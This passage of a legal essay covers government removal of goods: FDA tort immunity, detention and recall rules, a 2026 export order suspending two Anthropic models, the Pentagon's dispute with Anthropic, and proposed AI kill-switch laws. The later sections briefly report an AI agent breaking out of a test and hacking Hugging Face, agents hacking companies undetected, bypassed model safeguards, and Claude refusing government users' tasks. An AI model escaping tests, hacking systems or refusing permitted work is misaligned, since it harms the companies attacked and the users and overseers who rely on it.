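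That last figure shows a gap in the 1908 remedy. Even if the Mizokamis could have sued the inspectors, the value of the seized spinach would have covered about half a percent of their award. The Nutrilite company's lost sales had also far exceeded the value of its seized goods.

A special act is also a poor substitute for a right to sue. An owner must persuade both houses of Congress to pass a law about one family's crop, often against the advice of the agency that made the mistake. Growers in Chile could hardly rely on this, because they have no representatives in Congress.

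### Detained goods and the officials themselves

A third exception in the Tort Claims Act bars claims over the detention of goods by customs officers. In *Kosak v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to damage to property while customs officers are holding it. In 2008 the Court read the exception to cover other federal law enforcement officers, although Congress had by then restored the right to sue over some property seized for forfeiture.

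The exception could matter for perishable food, which can spoil while officers hold it. Customs officers held Chilean fruit at the ports in March 1989, so the exception might have blocked part of the growers' claim even if they had won the argument about the laboratory. The Third Circuit mentioned the exception only for comparison and did not need to decide whether it applied.

In 1908, the remedy the Supreme Court had in mind was a suit against the official, who was then personally liable for a wrongful seizure. Early in 1988, in *Westfall v. Erwin*, the Court still allowed some such suits against federal employees. It held that employees were immune from ordinary damages suits only when they were doing their jobs and using their own judgment. It reasoned that fear of a lawsuit cannot distort a decision if the employee has no decision to make. A technician following a fixed laboratory procedure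 might therefore have been liable.

Congress changed this later the same year. When a federal employee causes a loss by negligence on the job, the owner can now sue only the United States, which can rely on every exception in the Tort Claims Act. If an exception applies, the owner can't sue the employee instead. An owner can still claim that a federal official violated the Constitution, but the Supreme Court rarely allows damages suits on that ground, and the official can claim qualified immunity.

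The Tort Claims Act does not cover city and state officials. State law determines whether an owner can sue them for an ordinary mistake, and a federal civil rights law allows suits over constitutional violations, such as the suit over the demolished building in Buffalo. A Chicago food dealer today might therefore have a remedy against a city inspector that it would not have against the FDA.

### A warning about tomatoes

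An owner who cannot sue for negligence may still have a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. This claim does not depend on the Tort Claims Act or require proof that anyone was careless. Tomato growers in Florida and Georgia made this claim after the FDA blamed tomatoes for a salmonella outbreak.

Between April 23 and June 1, 2008, health officials recorded fifty-seven cases. On June 3 the FDA warned people in New Mexico and Texas that the outbreak appeared to come from certain raw red tomatoes. Four days later it advised restaurants and shops not to sell them unless they came from a list of safe sources that did not include Florida. Officials told reporters on June 13 that they suspected tomatoes from Florida or Mexico. Anthony DiMare, whose family company grew and packed tomatoes, later told Congress that customers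 had turned away trucks and tomatoes had stayed in the fields, as HortiDaily reported in *Tomato growers lose millions thanks to false FDA warning*.

On July 17 the FDA withdrew the warning. Investigators traced the outbreak to jalapeño and serrano peppers. Cooks often use these in small amounts, so people who fell ill may not have remembered eating them, according to *Seeing Red* (2016), an article on the lawsuits that followed. In all, 1,442 people reported falling ill, according to Penn State Food Safety, a university blog.

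The growers argued that the warning had wiped out the value of their crop as completely as a ban would have. The trial court dismissed their claim because the warning had no legal effect on their property. In *Dimare Fresh, Inc. v. United States* (2015), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals over many money claims against the government, rejected that reasoning. It said that officials can take property without a formal order if they coerce the owner. In an earlier case, a letter forbidding a company to dig for minerals on government land had been enough for the company's claim to go ahead.

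But the growers still lost, because nobody had coerced them and they were free to sell their tomatoes to anyone who would buy them. The judges reasoned that almost any official report about a product affects demand for it, and that the Constitution does not require payment whenever buyers react to information. They contrasted the warning with an order not to sell, which would have shut the growers out of the market. They called the question of whether the FDA had been right about the tomatoes "academic," because a taking does not depend on whether the government made a mistake.

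In *Dimare Fresh, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal of tomato growers who had lost because the FDA had not forced them to do anything. Another grower, Seaside Farm, sued for negligence and claimed losses of $15,036,293.95. The Fourth Circuit (2016) upheld the dismissal of that suit under the exception for discretionary judgments. According to Marler in *Public Health Doing Its Job is Legal*, the trial judge had found that no statute, regulation or policy specified how the FDA should warn the public.

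The distinction between a warning and an order makes sense as a reading of the Fifth Amendment, but it can give an agency a reason to avoid formal orders, because a warning can empty the shelves just as quickly without giving owners a claim for compensation. In the 1989 grape episode, the FDA barred fruit at the ports but, by the GAO's account, only recommended that shops remove what they already had.

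Even an order does not guarantee payment. The trial court in the tomato case distinguished *Yancey v. United States*, which involved a quarantine rather than advice, according to Midpage's case summary, *Dimare Fresh, Inc. v. United States* (2014). The owners in *Yancey* had won compensation for a healthy turkey flock that they sold for slaughter because of the quarantine. For many other restrictions, though, courts weigh the owner's loss, the expectations behind the investment and the nature of the government's action. Owners whose property has lost only part of its value can easily fail this test. The government also owes no compensation for a taking if the official lacked legal authority to act.

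The Federal Circuit added that governments have the "greatest leeway" to act without paying when they protect public health. It supported this by quoting an earlier decision that cited the Chicago poultry case. Peckham's opinion in that case is odd support, because it left officials liable for destroying good food. Courts have kept the broad power he approved, but much of the protection he relied on has disappeared.

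### Who should pay for a mistake

The main defense of these rules is that officials who fear lawsuits may wait too long in an emergency. Stapleton asked what the next FDA commissioner would do with conflicting evidence of poison if the government had just paid for the whole Chilean harvest. He thought the commissioner's safest course would be to wait for better data, while people might be eating poisoned fruit. A single decision could also harm an enormous number of people, and years of litigation would occupy the agency's most valuable staff.

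Roth answered that liability for careless testing would encourage careful testing. An agency that could not test reliably could still withdraw the fruit as a precaution. She was right that liability would improve laboratories, but it would not remove the pressure on a commissioner who must decide before the tests are finished. That pressure is weaker than it was for a nineteenth-century health officer, because the Treasury would pay any damages. But officials may still worry about their agency's reputation and about spending months answering questions from the growers' lawyers.

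The exception for discretionary judgments also protects officials who decide not to act. If the FDA had said nothing and the tomatoes had been contaminated, people who fell ill would have faced the same obstacle to suing as the growers did. If only the growers could sue, the agency would have a financial reason to stay silent whenever the evidence was uncertain.

This is a good argument against letting owners sue over an official's judgment, but it does not show that owners should bear the loss. Congress could compensate owners for harmless property, as Holmes had suggested for healthy animals, without asking whether anyone had been negligent or making the commissioner explain his reasoning. The public benefits from quick action even when it turns out to be unnecessary, so it is fairer for taxpayers to share the cost than for the growers who happened to fall under suspicion to bear it alone.

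It is hard to decide which losses to cover. Paying only for goods that officials seize or ban would keep the cost down, but the Mizokamis would have received almost nothing for the fields they plowed under. A rule that covered every lost sale would have compensated the Mizokamis, but it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars after a single warning, and courts would have to work out how much of each loss the government had caused. The Federal Circuit left rules for mistaken warnings to Congress.

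A payment scheme would also need a way to establish that the property had been harmless. The Mizokamis could prove this because there was still spinach to test. Even if a law had entitled the Chilean growers to payment, they might never have been able to prove it, because the technicians had mashed both suspect grapes.

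## Food and drug powers today: detention and recall with a fast hearing

In 1908 Justice Peckham doubted that Chicago could keep suspect food off the market until a hearing was over. Congress has since allowed federal officials to do this by ordering that the food stay where it is or ordering a company to stop selling it. In both cases the owner can get a hearing within days. The Congressional Research Service's *Food Recalls and Other FDA Administrative Enforcement Actions* explains that the FDA can take these steps itself but must go through a court to seize food.

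### Holding food in place

Administrative detention is an order that keeps food where officials found it, or in a secure place nearby, while they decide whether to go to court. Congress created this power over food in a 2002 law on bioterrorism. Under the U.S. Code, any qualified FDA employee who finds suspect food during an inspection can issue the order, but needs approval from the FDA's district director or someone more senior. The order can last up to 20 days, or 30 if the FDA needs the time to file for a seizure or an injunction. Until it ends, nobody may move the food without the FDA's permission, and the owner cannot get it back by posting a bond.

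An order like this would have suited the dispute over the Chicago poultry. Poultry now has its own detention law, separate from the FDA's, in the U.S. Code provisions on poultry inspection.

Congress made food detention much easier in the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011. Officers previously needed "credible evidence or information indicating" a threat of serious harm or death, but now need only "reason to believe" that food is misbranded or adulterated (roughly, contaminated or otherwise unfit). The new standard took effect in July 2011, and the FDA made it permanent in February 2013, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *FDA Adopts Final Rule Authorizing Broad Authority to Detain Food* (2013). The 20- and 30-day limits were already in the Federal Register's *Administrative Detention of Food for Human or Animal Consumption* (2004).

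The change lowered the amount of evidence officers need and removed the requirement of serious danger. That helps an inspector who finds mouse droppings in a grain warehouse but cannot show that anyone would become gravely ill. It also lets officials detain harmless food because of its label. Carvajal (2011) noted in *FDA Updates Guidance on Administrative Detention of Food* that the power covers dietary supplements. Officials could not have detained Nutrilite under the 2002 wording, since nobody called it dangerous, but today they probably could if they had reason to believe its booklet was misleading.

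The detention section does not limit how many times officials can detain the same product over the same label. But they can hold the food for only 30 days without going to court, and there they can bring only one seizure suit per alleged misbranding unless an exception applies.

### Appealing a detention

Anyone who could claim the food in a seizure suit can appeal the detention to the FDA. The agency then has five days to offer an informal hearing and either confirm or end the order. If it fails to do so, the order ends automatically. In 2012, Congress gave the FDA a similar power to detain drugs, and the agency must also decide those appeals within five days. But the drug provision does not say that a detention ends if the FDA misses the deadline.

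If the FDA confirms a food detention, the owner can ask a court to review it, because the law treats the confirmation as the agency's final decision. The Nutrilite company had no such right in 1950. The FDA can still end the owner's appeal to the agency by filing a seizure or injunction suit. The owner must then defend the food in court, where no five-day deadline applies.

The agency that ordered the detention also holds the hearing, which is the drawback Judge Campbell saw in an FDA hearing for Alcon. This matters less here because the owner waits only a few days and can still go to court afterward.

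Perishable food has a tighter schedule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines it as food that is not heated, frozen or otherwise preserved well enough to keep its quality for more than seven days in normal storage, so the frozen poultry in Chicago would not have counted. The owner has two calendar days after receiving the order to appeal (CustomsMobile, *What are the requirements for submitting an appeal?*), and the FDA should hold any hearing within two days of the appeal. For other food, the owner has four days to tell the FDA that he intends to request a hearing (J. J. Keller, 2025).

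If the FDA wants to seize perishable food it has detained, it must send its recommendation to the Justice Department within four calendar days of the detention order, unless something such as a confirmatory test takes longer. This rule was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *What expedited procedures apply when FDA initiates a seizure action*.

Even this schedule may be too slow for some food. An owner who takes both days to appeal may not get a decision until the seventh day, when a crate of berries could be worthless. The detention law provides no compensation if the FDA was wrong. The short deadlines can also hurt owners who need time to find a lawyer or have the food tested. Under the FDA's ordinary hearing rules, people get at least three working days to request a hearing, but FindLaw lists this among the rules that the detention procedure changes.

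### Recall: stopping sales before the hearing

Officials can detain only food they have found. Once a company has shipped food to hundreds of shops, it usually knows better than anyone else where the food went, so the quickest remedy is to make the company recall it. Before 2011, the FDA generally had to persuade companies to recall food or get a court order. The Food Safety Modernization Act gave the agency the power to order recalls of any food it regulates except infant formula, which has separate rules.

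The U.S. Code sets a much higher standard for recall than for detention. To order a recall, the FDA must find a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated or its label breaks the allergen rules, and that the food will cause serious illness or death in people or animals. Most misleading labels do not meet this standard, so the FDA could not have used this power against Nutrilite.

The FDA must first give the company a chance to stop selling the food and recall it voluntarily. If the company refuses or misses the deadline, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately and to tell its suppliers, distributors and shops to do the same. The FDA can limit the order to certain areas or markets if that would not endanger public health.

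The company can then have an informal hearing, which must take place as soon as possible and within two days of the order. The company can dispute both the order to stop sales and the case for a recall. If the FDA still thinks the food must come off the market, it changes the order to require a recall and sets a timetable. Otherwise it must cancel or modify the order. Only the FDA's commissioner can order or cancel a recall, which avoids the confusion over who had the power to approve the Nutrilite seizures.

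This order protects the public without forcing the company to recall its stock before the company has had a hearing. Stopping sales for two days costs money, but the company can resume them if it wins. A recall is much harder to reverse once shops have returned or destroyed the food.

The two-day deadline offers limited protection. The law does not say how soon after the hearing the FDA must decide, or that the order ends if the hearing is late. A company may also lose customers because of news of the order before the hearing, as the Nutrilite company did because of news of the seizures.

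Congress has used much the same procedure for other products, but with more time for the hearing. The FDA has ten days to hold a hearing after ordering a company to stop distributing a cosmetic, under the law reproduced in vLex's *Mandatory recall authority*. The U.S. Code also allows ten days for controlled substances.

### The kratom recall of 2018

In the spring of 2018, the FDA ordered a food recall for the first time. The order went to Triangle Pharmanaturals of Las Vegas, which sold powdered kratom, a Southeast Asian plant that acts on some of the same brain receptors as morphine. Oregon health officials had collected two samples of the company's products from a shop in Tigard, and the FDA had collected four more. All six tested positive for salmonella. According to the FDA (2018), the company denied investigators access to its records, and its employees refused to discuss the findings.

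On Friday, March 30, the FDA formally asked Triangle to recall the products voluntarily and warned that it could otherwise order the company to stop distribution. Triangle did not comply, and on Saturday the FDA ordered it to stop distributing the products and to notify everyone who handled them. The agency offered an informal hearing, but Triangle did not request one in time.

The recall order came on April 2, three days after the FDA's request. FDA's *Amended Order* (2018), signed by Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, gave Triangle 24 hours to notify its customers and issue a press release. Customers were to return the products to Triangle for destruction. Within five days of starting the recall, the company had to report how much product it had made and where it had shipped it.

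The deadline for requesting a hearing fell on Easter weekend, which would have made it hard for a company to gather evidence. Triangle was not an especially sympathetic example, though, since it had already refused to cooperate with investigators, and the FDA addressed Monday's order to its owner in care of a lawyer in New York, with a copy to another in Las Vegas.

A hearing could have examined how broad the order should be. The FDA had six positive samples, but it ordered the recall of every food product containing powdered kratom that Triangle had made, processed, packed or held. Triangle might have argued that some batches were clean. But the FDA had little chance of telling clean batches from contaminated ones while the company withheld its records, so a broad order was reasonable unless Triangle produced better information.

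At the time, the salmonella strains in Triangle's products had not been linked to the national outbreak that investigators were trying to trace. That outbreak made 199 people ill in 41 states and put 38 percent of them in hospital, but nobody died, according to the CDC's *2018 Salmonella Infections Linked to Kratom (Final Update)* (2018). The law required the FDA to show a reasonable probability of serious harm, not that Triangle's products had made anyone sick. The test results were much better evidence of that probability than the outbreak was.

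The FDA also warned people to avoid kratom from any manufacturer because of the risk of addiction and reports of deaths. An agency with such concerns might be tempted to use a contamination case to drive a product off the market. Gottlieb said the recall was based only on the salmonella, and the positive tests support him.

Triangle agreed to comply after the order but did not begin at once. CIFOR's *IMPORTANT FDA INFORMATION* (2018) reproduces a message in which the FDA told state regulators that the company had still not started the recall or supplied a full product list and its distribution records. The FDA asked states to have shops set the products aside and to use their own powers against any shop that refused. Shops could not know from the order what to remove until someone identified all the products, and Triangle, which had that information, had refused to cooperate.

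The order had named three products, but by April 13 the FDA (2018) listed twenty-six, sold under seven brand names. In its notice, *Triangle Pharmataturals Recalls Kratom Products Due to Potential Salmonella Contamination*, Triangle Pharmanaturals recalled all the kratom powder it had handled since April 4, 2017, and offered customers a full refund for returning it. The company had shipped products to twenty-four states, and said it had stopped making and distributing them.

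### Seizure, detention and recall compared

| | Court seizure | Food detention | Mandatory food recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The Justice Department brings the case, and a federal court decides it | An FDA employee, with a senior official's approval | The FDA commissioner |
| **Evidence** | Proof in court that the goods are adulterated, misbranded or otherwise unlawful | Reason to believe that the food is adulterated or misbranded | Reasonable probability of adulteration or an allergen violation, and of serious illness or death |
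| **When the owner is heard** | In court after the seizure, with no fixed deadline | After the detention, with a decision within five days of an appeal | Within two days of an order to stop sales, before any recall order |
| **What happens to the goods** | Held during the case, then released, or destroyed, sold or relabeled if the government wins | Held for up to 20 days, or 30 if the FDA needs time to sue | Taken off the market, and sometimes destroyed after their return |

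The FDA can use these powers together, for example by detaining food in a warehouse, seizing it before the detention expires, and asking the company to recall what it has already sold. Carvajal reported that by October 2011 the agency had announced its first seizure of food detained under the new standard.

### How often officials use these powers

Companies carry out almost all recalls voluntarily. There were 517 recalls of FDA-regulated food in 2025, the most in nine years, according to figures from the claims company Sedgwick in Claims Journal (2026). As of 2023, Triangle was still the only company that the FDA had ordered to recall food, according to Food & Beverage Insider's *FDA to host public hearing regarding recalls in September* (2023). In two other cases, the FDA began the mandatory recall process and the companies then recalled their products. Food Safety News' *FDA Reports Only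 One Use of Mandatory Recall Authority To Date* (2014) describes one of these cases, from February 2013, which involved salmonella-contaminated pet treats made by Kasel Associates Industries. FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority FY 2024* records no use of the power that year.

The two-day hearing has almost no track record, because the only company known to have received an order did not ask for a hearing. It is hard to say whether a company could prepare a serious defense in two days, or whether FDA officials would change their minds after hearing it.

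The FDA must report to Congress each year on the food recalls it orders, and must describe any it ordered without a test confirming that the food was adulterated. The detention section does not require a report, although officials need much less evidence to detain food and can do it without the commissioner. A yearly count of detentions, appeals and reversals would show whether the five-day hearing corrects mistakes.

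The record is similar for medical devices. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all voluntary. The FDA has ordered only four since Congress gave it that power in 1990, and manufacturers found the problem themselves in 96 percent of the recent cases, according to 24x7's *GAO Report Finds FDA Struggles to Meet Medical Device Recall Termination Goals*. Fear of an order may encourage some companies to act, but many recalls would probably happen without it, because companies also want to avoid lawsuits and keep their customers.

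Relying on companies to recall food voluntarily can be slow. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, found that people remained at risk for several weeks after the FDA learned of potentially hazardous food, because the agency had no procedures to ensure that companies promptly started voluntary recalls. The 2011 law lets the FDA set a deadline for a voluntary recall before ordering one, as it did with Triangle. A short deadline would keep the benefits of a voluntary recall without letting a company use negotiations to keep selling dangerous food.

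Even a prompt recall may leave products on sale. In a call for better compliance, the FDA said that some shops had kept stocking recalled products after receiving notice, and that some had put returned products back on sale.

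## June 2026: the export order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models that customers were already using. Both came from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The government used export controls, which limit what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners, whereas the FDA orders food recalls under a law that Congress wrote for that purpose. The export order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone.

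Anthropic had been in a separate dispute with the Pentagon since the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon asked it to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude. That dispute led to court rulings on whether the government must hear an AI company before acting against it, though it was not about a dangerous model.

### A letter on a Friday evening

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order came as a letter, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Anthropic had to suspend access to the two models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order did not affect its other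 models.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers "to ensure compliance." Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown shortly after midnight, about seven hours after the letter arrived. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the company cut off Americans too because it was difficult to restrict access by nationality alone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because many foreign nationals live in the United States.

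American customers therefore lost both models, although the order did not forbid them to use either one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality, which might keep a future order from shutting out everyone. But Anthropic said its model was available to hundreds of millions of people, and checking all their passports would be slow and intrusive.

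### The evidence and the lack of a hearing

The order followed a report that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. Amazon had reportedly given the administration the report, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), and the White House was worried about China's access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and said other companies' models could already do what the report showed. It also said it had worked with the US government and others to test the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. It conceded that no developer can yet make perfect safeguards, and warned that the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

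A senior official gave a different account two days later, saying that the company's reaction to concerns about Fable 5 had led to the controls and damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Both sides had reasons to present the facts in their own favor. If Anthropic was right about other companies' models, restricting only its own would have done little to keep those capabilities from foreigners. But a small gap in the safeguards of a very powerful model can worry officials, because someone may later find a larger one.

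The official's account suggests that the two sides discussed the problem before the letter arrived. Neither account describes a hearing, where Anthropic would have had a formal opportunity to see the evidence and answer it before the order took effect. Officials can learn a lot from an informal conversation, but a company may not know that they are considering an order, or what it would have to prove to prevent one.

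### Commerce's power and the courts

Anthropic did not name a law in its statement, but said the government had cited "national security authorities." Commerce's main power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act, sharing certain technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, which may explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff. Commerce can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a license, without first publishing a rule.

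It is less clear that the Act covers ordinary users of an AI model. They send questions and receive answers, while the model weights stay on servers the company controls or rents. Anthropic could have argued that it had not transferred anything the Act covers.

It would have been hard to get a court to consider that argument. People who object to a federal agency's decision can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from this kind of review, and from the general rules on public notice and formal agency hearings. A company can still claim that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but the second claim rarely succeeds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a Chinese textile company's attempt to use that second claim to block export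 restrictions.

If Commerce was relying on the 2018 Act, Anthropic's best claim would probably have been that it had a constitutional right to be heard. There is no known ruling on whether it had that right. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic said in a post quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

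*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions after reviewing the national security concerns, and that Anthropic had worked with the government. This does not show who was right on June 12, because officials may have decided that the risk was smaller than they had feared, or Anthropic may have reduced it.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Members of Congress later proposed such powers, which the next section describes.

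### The Pentagon's quarrel with a supplier

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

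On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal notice, dated March 3, arrived on March 4.

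A supply-chain risk here is roughly the danger that someone will sabotage or tamper with information technology the government buys. The Pentagon used two laws that define the term similarly. One covers national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use in a California federal court. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9.

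Ordinary customers could keep using Claude throughout both cases, and neither was about taking a dangerous model away from the public. In California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, but argued that it could not trust the company. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

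### The California rulings: notice should have come first

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic would probably win its due process claim, and she decided that claim in the company's favor in her final ruling on August 27. She also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public statements, but this was a separate free speech claim, and the due process claim did not depend on it.

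The government had not seized any of Anthropic's property, so Lin had to identify what else it had taken. She found that it had damaged the company's reputation and removed its right to compete for government work. Together, these harms affected a liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects. She did not decide whether Anthropic had lost property as well.

Lin then applied the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. Under that test, a court weighs what the person stands to lose against the government's interest, including the burden of more procedure. It also considers how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much another safeguard would help.

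The likelihood of a mistake counted heavily against the Pentagon. Its whole case for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change how it behaved during a military operation. Anthropic saw this reasoning only after it sued. It then explained that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model first. By the summer, the government was offering no evidence to the contrary.

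A letter to Anthropic in February could have brought out the same facts. This is the best argument in Lin's ruling, because it shows what earlier notice would have achieved in this case. The government also worried that a future model might contain hidden weaknesses. Lin answered that the Pentagon controlled when it deployed any new model, so it had time to hear the company.

She also saw little sign of urgency elsewhere. The Pentagon had accepted the disputed restrictions for more than a year and planned to remove Claude over six months. On March 4, the day the formal notice arrived, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about their contract talks, writing "we are very close here."

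The six-month period is weaker evidence than the email, because a government can urgently want to stop relying on a supplier and still need months to replace it safely. But an official who thinks a company might sabotage his systems is unlikely to be close to signing a contract with it.

Lin accepted that real urgency can justify acting before giving notice. A suspected terrorist group, for example, could move its money if warned of a freeze. But she required specific evidence of urgency, and a general appeal to national security was not enough. Without such evidence, the government had to notify the company, show it the unclassified material and let it respond, at least in writing, though it did not have to hold a trial.

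By this standard, the June export order would have been easier to defend than the designation. It concerned a reported flaw in a model that people were already using, and a delay might have let some of them exploit it. The government would still have had to support that fear with evidence. It would also have struggled to justify leaving the details out of the letter, because including them need not have delayed the order.

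### The appeals court: prompt notice afterward was enough

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, which normally requires the Pentagon to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. The head of an agency can delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must provide them as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem.

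Anthropic first asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation during the case, but the judges refused on April 8. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the order, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), they called the question of how urgent the situation must be to justify the shorter procedure novel and difficult.

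On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

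Katsas saw a more serious risk than Lin. He wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that a recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Lin had discussed what appear to be the same events and found them minor. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company did not object.

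Even on Katsas's view of the facts, a hearing could have been useful, because Anthropic could have explained why Claude had refused the requests and confirmed in writing that it accepted the military operation. But Katsas could reasonably defer to the Pentagon more than Lin did on whether it had time to ask Anthropic, since judges are poorly placed to decide how long an army at war can tolerate doubts about its software.

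The later hearing was slow. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3, three months after making it (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Anthropic complained that officials should have told it about that decision sooner (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). By comparison, the FDA has five days to decide an appeal against a food detention.

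### Where the two cases stand

The two courts ruled on partly different actions. Lin also considered the president's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with military contractors, neither of which offered Anthropic a later hearing within the government. The D.C. Circuit considered only the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company under the 2018 law, which expressly allows late notice in urgent cases. The law behind the designation challenged in California has no such rule on notice to the supplier.

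The two rulings still conflict despite these differences. The Pentagon made both designations at the same time in the same dispute. Lin thought the Constitution required notice beforehand because the government had shown no urgency, while the D.C. Circuit accepted notice afterward. Neither court has to follow the other. The government had appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

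On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the judges would probably agree to rehear it, because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

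## Proposed emergency powers over AI models: three designs from 2026

Three proposals for a legal process to halt dangerous AI models appeared between July and November 2026, and none of them is law. A bill in the House of Representatives would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown and hear the company afterward. A California agency proposed a similar power for the state, with court review while the model stays offline. Anthropic drafted a bill that would require the government to persuade a judge before halting a model.

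### Where the proposals came from

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House on July 23. The week before, the AI company Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous AI agent had hacked it. The agent was running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, and had broken out of a test, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

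In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*. It asked the state's Government Operations Agency to study, among other things, whether developers of the most advanced models should have to build a "kill switch" that independent organizations would keep checking. The order cited apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI, and AI agents that had hacked companies, sometimes undetected for months. The agency responded in November with the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom presented as a blueprint for state legislation (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). His term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

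Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16. The text was 37 pages long, had last been edited on September 29, and had no sponsor or bill number (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed in a statement that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

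| | AI Kill Switch Act | California report | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An incident has occurred, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain a dangerous system | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
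| **Who decides** | The Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| **Evidence** | The Secretary's finding, with no stated standard of proof | No standard among the governor's listed proposals | A case that convinces the judge, who does not defer to Commerce |
| **When the company is heard** | After the order: 48 hours to petition DHS, which has five days to answer | In court after a shutdown order, but before other corrective orders take effect | A judge must rule before any suspension |
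| **Duration** | No end date | While a court reviews the order | 45 days at first |
| **Penalties** | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | None among the governor's listed proposals | Amounts blank or in brackets |
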